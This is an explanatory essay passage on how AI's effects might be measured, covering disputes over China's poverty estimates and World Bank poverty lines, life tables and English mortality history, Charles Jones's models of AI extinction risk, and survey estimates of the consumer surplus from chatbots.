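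A low official price helps people only if the shops have the goods. China rationed food, and Sullivan and colleagues accept that people who could in theory afford five baskets probably could not have bought that many. Moatsos gave his East Asian estimates for 1980 and 1990 the lowest of four quality grades.

The non-food prices are an even bigger problem, because the October lists do not include them. Moatsos's method estimates them as a mark-up on food, so if the state makes food almost free, the method treats coal, clothing and rent as almost free too. This puts almost nobody in China in poverty before the reforms. When he instead projected back the non-food prices implied by the 1995 figures, the poverty rate came out at around 100%. He averaged the two results and published 53% for 1980 and 42% for 1990, while admitting that this was far from a solution.

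With Moatsos now as a co-author, Sullivan and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring the low figure. First, China controlled the prices of coal, cloth and housing as well as food, and freed them all at about the same time, so 1995 prices are a bad guide to the 1980s. Second, China ranked first or second in 25 of 29 comparisons with India, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico on measures such as child deaths, schooling and hospital beds in 1981 and 1990. In 1981 it had the lowest infant mortality of the five, and 66% of its people could read, compared with 41% in India.

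This is good evidence that the Bank's line was wrong to place China below India in 1981, but much weaker evidence for the 5.6% figure. Child deaths depend heavily on clean water and basic medicine, which China's village health workers were unusually good at providing and whose cost neither line includes. China did badly on few indicators, but one of them was food supply, at barely 2,100 calories per person in 1981. The comparisons also stop in 1990. If two-thirds of the population became unable to afford subsistence within the next five years, death rates or children's growth should have worsened, and checking for that would be more informative than any of the 29.

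Shaohua Chen and Martin Ravallion defend the standard account. They find substantial progress in China even on higher lines that rise with average income, so the decline in poverty is not an artefact of a very low line. Their finding doesn't settle what happened to the price of necessities.

Moatsos's long-run decline is better evidence against the claim that growth has done little for the poor, although its early figures are weak too. He gives every region's 1820 figures the lowest quality grade. Hickel and colleagues point out that most countries had no household surveys before about 1980, so the earlier figures depend on GDP growth, which misses much of what people produced for themselves. Food prices are also generally missing after 2008. Hickel and colleagues think poverty has probably not improved much since 2011. A later article on Naked Capitalism, *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged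 Since the 1980s?*, cites United Nations surveys in which the share of people without reliable access to food rose from 21% in 2014 to 30% in 2022. But many people who worry about food are well above subsistence, so this is only a rough guide to extreme poverty.

The measures largely agree about China after 1995. Both basic-needs estimates put extreme poverty at about 68% that year and show a large fall afterwards. The World Bank's line also shows a large fall.

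### When necessities get dearer and everything else gets cheaper

The dispute over China matters for AI because technology can also change the price of necessities relative to other goods. Suppose a person earns $3.20 a day and the basic basket costs $3.00, which puts them just above both lines. The general price level then falls by 10%, but the basket's price rises to $3.40 and their pay stays the same. By the Bank's method, their income has risen 11% to $3.56 (3.20 / 0.90). By the basic-needs method, they have become extremely poor because they can no longer buy the basket.

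A slightly poorer person could leave poverty by the Bank's method and enter it by the other at the same time. If they earn $2.80 and the cost of the basket rises from $2.70 to $2.90, they can no longer afford it, even though their measured income rises to $3.11.

In the first case, if necessities make up 30% of the general price index, everything else must have become 20% cheaper. AI could plausibly do something like this. It might sharply cut the cost of services that are mostly skilled mental work, such as software, accounting, translation and legal advice, but someone on $3.20 a day buys very little of these. Grain, rent and cooking fuel depend on land and energy, and AI could make both more expensive, because data centres compete for electricity and people who had grown rich from AI could bid up the price of land. The gap would be smaller where a country's price index gives food a heavy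 weight, as it usually does in poor countries. If AI instead raised harvests and made food cheaper, the Bank's method would understate the gain.

### A line that is too low, or that keeps moving

Pritchett and Viarengo (2026), in *Raising the Bar*, accept the Bank's line as a lower limit but think a much higher line is needed as well. They object to the focus axiom, economists' term for the property that a poverty measure does not change when people above the line gain or lose. An Indonesian household at the third percentile of its country is already above the line, so a rise in its income does not change measured poverty, just as a rise in a typical Dane's income does not.

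They show how much this leaves out by using the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth less to people who consume more. If a person consumes *c* a day, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/*c*^ρ, and published estimates of ρ centre on about 1.5. An extra dollar for someone on $6.85, at the time the highest line the Bank reported, is then worth (2.15/6.85)^1.5, or 18%, of what it is worth to someone on $2.15, but nearly 30 times what it is worth to the median Dane, on about $65.50. For someone on $21.50, an extra dollar is worth 3% of what it is worth to someone on $2.15 and about five times what it is worth to the median Dane. They therefore propose $21.50 in 2017 prices as an upper line, partly because it is ten times $2.15 and easy to remember. Estimates based on how much households spend on food also support a line at least that high.

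Bank staff replied to critics of this kind in August 2026, arguing that a poverty line should direct attention to those in greatest need. They said that raising it to $30 would shift attention at the margin to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, where the largest shares of the population have incomes just below that level. This is a fair objection to counting the people below $30, but it is weaker against Pritchett and Viarengo, who want to combine their line with measures that give more weight to people further below it.

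Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development argues in *An End to Extreme Poverty?* (2024) that measuring progress requires a fixed definition, and that the Bank has changed both its sample of countries and its method of averaging them.

| Year adopted | Line | Price year | How the Bank chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.00 | 1985 | Typical of a few countries with low incomes |
| 2001 | $1.08 | 1993 | Median of the ten lowest national lines |
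| 2008 | $1.25 | 2005 | Mean for the poorest countries by consumption |
| 2015 | $1.90 | 2011 | The 2008 set, updated for prices |
| 2022 | $2.15 | 2017 | Median for low-income countries |
| 2025 | $3.00 | 2021 | Median for low-income countries, newer lines |

Kenny found that the estimated poverty rate for 1996 was 20.5% in a 2000 paper, 28.5% in a 2008 paper and 31.3% in the World Bank's database in 2023. The Bank revises the whole series each time, so readers can compare decades within one edition but not across editions. The same problem affects anyone holding governments to their 2030 target, which has become harder to meet since they agreed to it.

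Economic growth could also break the definition. Kenny worked out what would happen to the $2.15 line if low-income countries grew by about 4% a year and kept their national poverty lines unchanged. In about twenty years, the Central African Republic and Sierra Leone would become too rich to count as low-income, and the median would drop to $1.64. The lower line would sharply reduce measured global poverty. Madagascar and Mozambique would leave the group soon afterwards, and the line would jump back up because only Burundi would remain. Once Burundi left too, there would be no countries from which to calculate a line. At the 20% growth that Amodei hopes for, the Central African Republic and Sierra Leone would leave the group in four to five years.

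### Judging AI by the line

The line tracks something that matters, since almost any account of welfare implies that going from $2 a day to $4 makes a life better. But it leaves out what people get without paying for it. Kenny notes that the death rate of children under five at a given poverty rate has halved since 1990. A cheap vaccine that AI helped to design might save many children without changing the poverty count.

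Attributing changes in extreme poverty to AI would be very hard. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* shows that China and India account for most of the fall since 1990. Four decades later, economists still disagree about why China's poverty rate changed. The Bank's method for updating old surveys adds a problem specific to AI, because it assumes that everyone's income in a country grows at the rate shown in the national accounts. If AI raised a country's GDP mainly through profits, the Bank's estimates would show the poor sharing in the gain until a new survey corrected them. The Bank's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections made this way.

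A government could improve its poverty figure cheaply, because so many people in poor countries live within a few cents of any poverty line. Suppose the line is $3.00 a day, and 100 people live on $2.90 and 100 on $1.50. If the government takes ten cents a day from each person in the poorer group and gives it to the other group, the number of extremely poor people halves.

Economists can also measure how far people fall below the poverty line. They express each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, raise it to a power α, and add up the results. This gives the headcount when α = 0 and the poverty gap when α = 1. When α = 2, larger shortfalls get extra weight.

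| | Before the transfer | After |
|---|---|---|
| People below $3.00 (α = 0) | 200 | 100 |
| Sum of gaps (α = 1) | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Sum of squared gaps (α = 2) | 25.1 | 28.4 |

The squared measure gets worse, as it should. The depth of poverty matters in the real data too. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption among the extremely poor rose by only about 10% between 1990 and 2026, to $1.95 a day, while the world average rose by about 70%.

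Other ways of gaming the count work whatever the value of α. Kenny mentions political interference in India's surveys, and a later section covers falsified statistics. Switching to the basic needs line would not remove the temptation either. A government could fix low prices for the foods in the basket and report those prices to the statisticians, and measured poverty would fall even if shops had none of those foods to sell.

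## Life expectancy

Kenny found that far fewer young children now die at any given poverty rate, which is a reason to measure lifespans directly. Life expectancy doesn't need adjusting for price changes, and it rises when a vaccine or a clean water supply keeps people alive, regardless of who paid for it. Historians also have national estimates for England covering about 500 years. However, most people misunderstand what the term means.

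### How a life table works

The usual figure is period life expectancy, the average lifespan of a newborn who met this year's death rates at every age. Statisticians work it out with a life table. From the number of deaths at each age and the number of people alive at that age, they estimate *q*ₓ, the chance that someone aged *x* dies within a year. They then take an imaginary group of 100,000 babies, *l*₀, through those chances one year at a time:

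*l*ₓ₊₁ = *l*ₓ × (1 − *q*ₓ)

People who die during a year live for about half of it on average, so the group lives a total of roughly (*l*ₓ + *l*ₓ₊₁) / 2 years between ages *x* and *x* + 1. Adding these years over all ages and dividing by 100,000 gives life expectancy at birth.

William Farr, a statistician at England's General Register Office, built a national life table from the deaths of 1841. According to a review of *The Fifth Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths and Marriages*, 85,369 of every 100,000 babies in the table reach their first birthday. At 40, there are 53,825 still alive, of whom 691 die within the year, a chance of 1.3%. At 60 the chance is 3%. The table gives a life expectancy at birth of 41 years.

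The average age at death in England in 1841 was only 29. The Registrar-General, quoted in an 1845 review of the *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners* on large towns, explained that the population had been growing by 1.41% a year for forty years. A growing population has many children for every old person, so children make up a large share of the deaths even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same.

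Suppose half of every generation dies at 5 and the other half at 75, which makes life expectancy 40. If births grow by 1.41% a year, 2.7 times as many five-year-olds as 75-year-olds die this year, because the younger group was born 70 years later. The average age at death this year is then 24.

Victorian reformers often used the average age at death instead of life expectancy. Edwin Chadwick, who campaigned for sewers and clean water, published it by town and class. A review of his *General Report on the Sanatory Condition of the Labouring Population* concluded that labourers in rural Rutland lived two and a half times as long as those in Liverpool's cellars. Chadwick's average age at death for Liverpool was 17. Life expectancy there between 1838 and 1844 was 28, which is still terrible but much less so than his figure suggests.

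An 1846 review of *The Sixth Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* gives other examples of how average age at death can mislead. England and London had the same average age at death, 29, although life expectancy was 41 in England and 37 in London. Greenwich ranked as the healthiest district in London by average age at death because its hospital housed many old men.

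### English towns and a misleading average

Life expectancy in England stalled between about 1820 and 1870, while the urban population grew from 4.2 million to 14 million. This looks like evidence that industrial towns were making people less healthy. But towns were deadlier than the countryside long before the factories, so moving people into them would pull the average down even if towns were improving. These invented numbers show how:

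| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rural life expectancy | 45 | 46 |
| Urban life expectancy | 30 | 33 |
| Share of people in towns | 30% | 55% |
| Average for the country | 40.5 | 38.9 |

National life expectancy can fall even while it rises in both town and country, if enough people move to towns where death rates are higher. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* (Davenport, 2021) describes the demographer Bob Woods's argument that something like this happened in England. If town death rates had stayed at their eighteenth-century level, the doubling of the urban share of the population between 1801 and 1861 would have cut national life expectancy substantially.

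The long-run evidence supports him. Quakers born in London between 1700 and 1749 had a life expectancy of about 21, although they were fairly well off. A century later even Liverpool and Manchester had higher life expectancies than that, and London's was only four years below the national average.

Historians disagree more about the decades after 1820. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that life expectancy in large towns fell to 29 or 30 in the 1830s and 1840s, and Szreter blamed town governments that would not pay for sanitation. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that the estimated fall between the 1820s and 1830s depends on burial records from Glasgow alone. She finds that death rates did rise, especially for children aged one to four, but that they also rose in the countryside and abroad, and stayed high until about 1870. The timing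 matches a rise and fall in the virulence of scarlet fever.

If she is right, a bacterium caused much of what historians have blamed on industry. The earlier improvement is also hard to credit to industry, because smallpox vaccination and changes in infant feeding contributed a good deal to it. The data are poor, because England only began compulsory registration of deaths in 1837 and parish registers had been deteriorating since about 1780.

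The world average has the same weakness as England's. A growing share of babies are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where lives are shortest, so global life expectancy could stall even if life expectancy rose in every country.

### Income and lifespan

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The resulting curve, now called the Preston curve, rises steeply and then flattens, so an extra $1,000 a year goes with several more years of life in a very poor country and hardly any in a rich one.

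Preston also found that the whole curve had moved upwards over time. A country with a given income in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than one with the same income in the 1930s. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the world's gain in life expectancy over that period. He attributed the rest to things that did not depend on a country's own income, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides.

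Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers objected in 1996 that income matters more than Preston's result suggests. They estimated that the developing world's weak growth in the 1980s had caused more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone. Income and medical knowledge can both matter, since a country needs money to deliver a vaccine that someone else invented. Preston's result means that a rise in GDP from AI is a poor guide to how much longer people will live.

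### The United States since 2014

Life expectancy can fall while GDP per person grows, as it did in the United States, where it went from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.6 in 2017. The main cause was a rise in deaths from drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol among people in early and middle adulthood. Covid then cut life expectancy from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021.

Period life expectancy assumes that the year's death rates will last forever, so it exaggerates the effect of a temporary disaster. The 2.4-year fall does not mean that the life of a baby born in 2021 was shortened by that much.

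U.S. life expectancy recovered just as quickly, to 77.5 years in 2022 and 78.4 in 2023, according to Tsai's *New Reports Confirm U.S. Life Expectancy Increased while Drug Overdose Deaths Decreased* (2024). The newest official figure is 79.0 for 2024, which the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) describes as the highest ever. The country still lags behind other wealthy nations, experts told Michigan Public (2026).

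US life expectancy probably rose again in 2025. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional age-adjusted death rate for 2025 that is 4.6% lower than in 2024 and the lowest on record. It does not estimate life expectancy, which requires the final data.

American life expectancy rose by a year and a half between 2022 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but AI doesn't seem to be the main cause of the rise. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) attributes the latest increase largely to fewer deaths from accidents (which include most overdoses), Covid, heart disease, cancer and homicide. The death rate fell by 16% among people aged 25 to 34 and by only 2% among those aged 75 to 84, as one would expect from a receding overdose epidemic. If AI were curing the diseases of old age, the death rate would probably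 have fallen more among older people.

### Whether lifespans are nearing a limit

Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* in 2024 that very large gains in lifespan are implausible this century. They found that improvements in life expectancy slowed between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men would ever reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing.

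Gains have slowed because rich countries have already prevented most deaths in childhood, and preventing one gives a person decades of extra life. Further gains have to come from preventing deaths among older people, which adds fewer years because they soon face other risks. In the American data for 2024, the death rate is five times as high at ages 75–84 as at 55–64, so it doubles about every nine years of age. Halving everyone's risk of death would therefore be like making everyone nine years younger, and would add about nine years to life expectancy. Reaching the lifespan of 150 that Amodei forecast would take about eight halvings, which would cut death rates to roughly 1/250 of their present level.

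Life expectancy has passed such limits before. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest female life expectancy of any country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, exceeding one supposed limit after another. But Olshansky and two colleagues suggested in 1990 that average life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85, and no large country has reached that yet. José Andrade and colleagues also forecast in 2025 that gains would slow for people born after 1938, mostly because so few child deaths were left to prevent.

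On present trends, Olshansky is probably right. His forecast excludes drugs that slow ageing, which Amodei expects AI to deliver, so the two forecasts do not contradict each other. The slow, well-documented trend in life expectancy in countries such as Japan and Switzerland is a useful baseline, because a sudden gain of several years at older ages would be hard to explain without some new treatment.

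Any effect of AI on life expectancy could take a long time to appear. Trials and approval of a new drug usually take most of a decade, and prevention is slower still. American cigarette consumption per person peaked in the early 1960s, but lung cancer deaths among men did not peak until around 1990. Even a major medical success might raise life expectancy only modestly. An official calculation for 1999–2001 found that eliminating cancer altogether would add about three years to American life expectancy, since most people who die of cancer are old enough that they would otherwise die of something else fairly soon.

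### Years lived badly

Life expectancy counts a year of severe dementia the same as a year of good health. Healthy life expectancy is meant to correct this by weighting each year by how healthy people are. If a woman is in full health until 75 and then lives ten more years with a condition that takes away 30% of full health, she has 75 + 10 × 0.7 = 82 healthy years.

The World Health Organization estimates that global life expectancy was about 73 years in 2019 and healthy life expectancy about 63.5. Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic found in 2024 that the gap between the two had widened from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019, and that it was widest in the United States, at 12.4 years. An AI system that kept frail people alive without improving their health would widen the gap further.

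Adjusting life expectancy for illness makes the measure more valid but less comparable. The weights come from surveys in which people judge which of two described illnesses is worse, and data on how many people have each illness are much patchier than data on deaths. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted measure includes loneliness, boredom or lack of purpose. If AI made many people miserable without making them ill, both could keep rising.

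### When deaths are hard to fake

Life expectancy is harder for governments to falsify than poverty or income, at least where they register every death. A death involves a family, a doctor, a burial and often a pension or an inheritance, so a government would have to alter several records. Demographers can also compare two censuses and work out how many people must have died in between.

The World Health Organization estimated in 2021 that four in ten deaths worldwide went unregistered, and nine in ten in Africa. For countries without registration, demographers survey mothers about how many of their children have died, and often use models to estimate adult death rates. AI's effect on lifespans would therefore be hardest to measure where AI could do the most good.

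Officials can also distort the figures by changing how they classify deaths. If hospitals recorded two newborn deaths in every thousand births as stillbirths, those babies would drop out of the table and life expectancy would rise by about two months. A later section discusses whether Cuba's infant mortality figures contain errors of this kind.

Classification is difficult even for honest statisticians. Death certificates in the United States often misstate race, and Xu and colleagues report that this understates the death rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives by 34% before correction. The provisional death rate for multiracial Americans fell by 44% in 2025, from 334 to 187 per 100,000, although the number of deaths rose slightly. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a change in the population estimates may have affected small groups' rates. The national figure is much more reliable than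 those for small groups, which makes it harder to measure whether AI benefits everyone.

### Risks that have not happened yet

Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone. Life tables do not reflect this risk because they include only deaths that have already occurred.

The omission can be large. Take a person who would otherwise be certain to live for 80 years, and add a constant chance *p* each year that everyone dies. The expected length of life is

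[1 − (1 − *p*)⁸⁰] / *p*

With *p* at 0.5%, this comes to about 66 years. The 14 years lost are more than four times what Americans would gain from eliminating cancer. Official life expectancy would still be 80 until the catastrophe. If the danger lasted only ten years, the expected life would be about 76.

A statistical office could not easily include the risk of human extinction in its life expectancy figures, because extinction has no observed frequency. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. An official measure that included such estimates would depend heavily on whom the office asked, and AI companies would have an incentive to argue for a low number.

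In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large the risk from AI would have to be to outweigh the benefits. He first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as society runs it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life for an average American is worth about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they value each extra dollar less and staying alive more, so running the AI becomes steadily less attractive. On his assumptions, society should stop running it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

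How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures by γ (Pritchett and Viarengo's ρ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and at a yearly extinction risk of 1% it makes sense to run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is the same, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, Jones would not run the AI at all for either value of γ.

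His second model has a single risk, δ, at the moment society adopts AI. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

The table shows the largest risk that passes this test when AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year.

| γ | AI raises growth only | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Putting Pritchett and Viarengo's central value of 1.5 into Jones's formula gives about 10% and 34%. Infinite consumption hardly changes the result when γ is 2 or more, because consumption can add only a limited amount of welfare. When γ is 2, it raises the acceptable risk from growth alone to only 7%. Longer lives matter far more because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction: both affect how many years people live.

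The large numbers in the right-hand column, however, depend on Jones's simplifying assumption that everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year regardless of age. Halving that chance doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real death rates rise steeply with age, and halving them would add about nine years, or 11%. If life expectancy in his model rose by 11%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be about 10%, not 29%.

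Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. A single cutoff for all of society also obscures a conflict between poor people and rich people. In his model, the poor would accept more risk because they would gain the most from extra consumption.

Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), takes AI's development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, by a method that a later section explains. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is 1% and spending could remove up to half of it, the paper puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, counting only people alive today.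 The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The best level of spending falls to zero in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, and nobody has good evidence on how much spending would reduce the risk.

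## What people would need to be paid to give up chatbots

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so the consumption figures Jones uses leave out most of the benefit. GDP counts what a chatbot company sells, such as subscriptions and advertising, and what it spends on data centres. A student who uses the free version every day adds almost nothing to GDP.

A free product can even lower GDP. In *GDP-B*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of photography. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Spending on film and developing disappeared, and camera sales then fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023 as smartphones replaced most cameras. Both changes lowered GDP, even though people were taking more photos.

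What the photographers gained is consumer surplus, the value of a good to its users beyond what they pay for it. GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors to add this surplus to GDP. They define a consumer's total income as

*T* = *p*·*q* + *w*·*z*

where *p* and *q* are the prices and quantities of goods people buy, *z* is the quantity of free goods and *w* is the price the economists impute to them. GDP-B growth is the rise in *T* after inflation. If a household spends $60,000 in both of two years, and in the second year gains a free service worth $600 to it, GDP growth is zero and GDP-B growth is 1%. By this method, Facebook added about 0.05 percentage points a year to American growth between 2003 and 2017. GDP-B still inherits other faults of real GDP, which the next section discusses.

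The imputed price comes from willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. For goods people pay for, this amount should already have the price subtracted, because anyone who gives up a subscription also saves the fee.

### One offer per person

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied this method to chatbots. They surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a single amount of money, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

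One yes or no reveals little about a person, but the answers together show how acceptance rises with the offer. The economists fitted a logit curve, a standard S-shaped formula for the chance of a yes:

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

where *p* is now the size of the offer, and α and β are numbers they chose to fit the answers. Half of users accept when the exponent is zero, so the median is e^(−α/β). To get the mean, they added up the share who would refuse at each dollar from $0 to $500, which is the area under the refusal curve.

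| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment required, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment required, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Yearly total using the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly total using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The main estimate for 2026 is $172 billion ($124.50 per user per month × 115.3 million users × 12 months). The economists compare this with the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on generative AI in 2025, and conclude that users rather than companies receive most of the benefit.

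The last row, which is not in the paper, multiplies the median by the number of users. It shows what the benefit would be if everyone valued chatbots as the median user does, which is less than a tenth of the headline figure. It isn't a better estimate of the total, because the total depends on the mean. Half of users would accept less than $11.48 to give up every AI tool for a month, so most of the $172 billion goes to a minority who value the tools very highly. The median valuation is about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users, and using AI for work adds about $9. Income makes little difference.

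An earlier set of answers shows how much the few matter. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives the share of users who turned down each offer:

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of $98, half of which lies between $150 and $400. At the low end, 44% of users would have given up AI for a dollar.

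Collis dates this survey to the end of 2024, but the table gives the same mean and median that the April 2026 paper reports for July 2025, so it is probably the same survey. That would make the two waves hard to compare, because this survey's offers stopped at $400. On the 2026 curve, the range from $400 to $500 adds about $18 to the mean, so the higher ceiling could account for about two-thirds of the $26.50 rise, though not for the rise in the median. Collis and Brynjolfsson also used the $98 figure for their estimate of $97 billion in 2024, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes, so the increase to $116 billion came entirely from a larger number of users.

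The newest survey, from July 2026, puts the total at $183 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the value per user fell slightly after March, but the number of users grew enough to raise the total. If the value per user was at most $124.50 a month, $183 billion a year implies at least 122 million users.

### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in these surveys had to give up anything. The economists concede that people may answer hypothetical questions carelessly, but argue that the bias should be similar in each wave, so changes between waves are more reliable than the levels in any one wave. This argument holds only if the surveys are otherwise alike.

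Researchers can offer people real money to give up social media. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), one in every 100 respondents had a chance to collect up to $100 for deactivating Instagram for a month. Researchers can check whether an Instagram account is inactive, but verifying that someone had stopped using every chatbot would be much harder. For Facebook, Collis reports that valuations with real money were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. If the same held for AI, hypothetical surveys would understate its value.

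The answers seem unstable. In May 2025, Brynjolfsson presented preliminary results from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, in which the median valuation of ChatGPT alone was $25 a month. The later paper reports a median of $0.52 for all AI tools together in a small survey from December 2024, even though losing every AI tool can't be a smaller loss than losing one of them.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and typically finished in just over three minutes. The sample matched the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, but 56% had at least a bachelor's degree, far more than in the population as a whole. The economists answer that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from a separate study. They also found no reliable link between having a degree and valuing AI more.

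The $500 ceiling lowers the mean, because 12% of respondents refused that amount. If those people needed an average of $1,000, the mean would be $60 higher. But the fitted curve implies that about 18% would refuse $500, so it overstates how many people value AI very highly.

A blogger, stevenc81, thinks in *What AI is actually worth* that the true total is nearer $25 billion. He notes that people typically demand about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. He also asks why 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month if AI is worth $124.50 to the average user. The second argument is weak because those users have a free version, so declining the paid one shows only that the upgrade is worth less than $20 a month to them.

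The first argument is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already have, which is true if the question is how much they would lose without it. But someone comparing today's world with one in which chatbots had never appeared could reasonably ask what people would have paid to get them, and that amount might be several times smaller than what they would accept to give them up.

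Valuations in money also make countries hard to compare. In a 13-country study that Brynjolfsson describes, the median user wanted $11 a month to give up Facebook in Romania and $57 in Norway. This is probably because $11 matters more to a Romanian than to a Norwegian, rather than because Facebook does five times as much for Norwegians. Pritchett and Viarengo gave the same reason for weighting poorer people's gains more heavily.

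### Quitting alone and quitting together

A more fundamental objection is that a person can demand a large payment to give up a product and still wish it did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money.

The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then answered the same question assuming that the researchers had also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to deactivate. The averages fell to $39 and $37, because a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. Finally, the students put a value on deactivating all participants' accounts, including their own, and could say that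 they would pay for it to happen.

On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for everyone to stop using the platform, and Instagram users would have paid $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform's existence.

These results are consistent if staying off a platform is unpleasant when everyone else is on it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's welfare from using the product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) their welfare from not using it. Set welfare in a world without the product, *u*(0, 0), at zero. For a free product, the two measures are

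individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

surplus from the product's existence = *u*(1, *X*)

On average, TikTok users are $24 worse off than they would be if no one used it, but any one of them would be $79 worse off if they left alone (*u*(0, *X*) = −$79). Willingness to accept measures the $55 difference and counts it as a benefit. It counts people who never use the product as zero, though 83% of the TikTok non-users in the experiment would have paid for everyone else to stop.

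The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers would run the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, which respondents thought was about 45% likely for Instagram. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would still have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. College students may also worry more than older people about being left out. Still, general hostility to technology is unlikely to explain the result, because the same procedure gave map apps a large positive value.

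### Chatbots at school and at work

Fear of missing out explains much of the social media result. Chatbots are less social, but people may use them to avoid falling behind. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked American, British and Canadian parents what they would pay for three months of a premium chatbot, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. Parents gave an amount for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. They would pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use, and over 60% more when 80% used AI than when 20% did.

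The researchers also told half the parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they couldn't use it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but were willing to pay just as much. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each parent does better by allowing AI, whatever the others do, but many would prefer that nobody had it.

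Support for a ban did not fall when parents heard that more teenagers used AI, as would be expected if they took other families' use as a sign that the product was good. But only half of those recruited passed the comprehension question, and the researchers did not ask parents to put a price on the whole school stopping. The experiment shows that pressure from others raises the value parents place on AI, but not that this value would be negative if everyone could quit together.

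Something similar could happen at work, where nearly half of the respondents in the March 2026 survey used AI. Imagine ten freelance translators who each earn $3,000 a month. One starts using a chatbot, cuts her prices and takes clients from the others. Soon all ten use it, prices fall and each earns $2,500. A translator who gave it up while the others kept using it would earn only $1,500, so each would need to be paid $1,000 a month to quit. A survey would record a monthly surplus of $1,000 for each translator, even though the chatbot had reduced each one's income by $500 a month.

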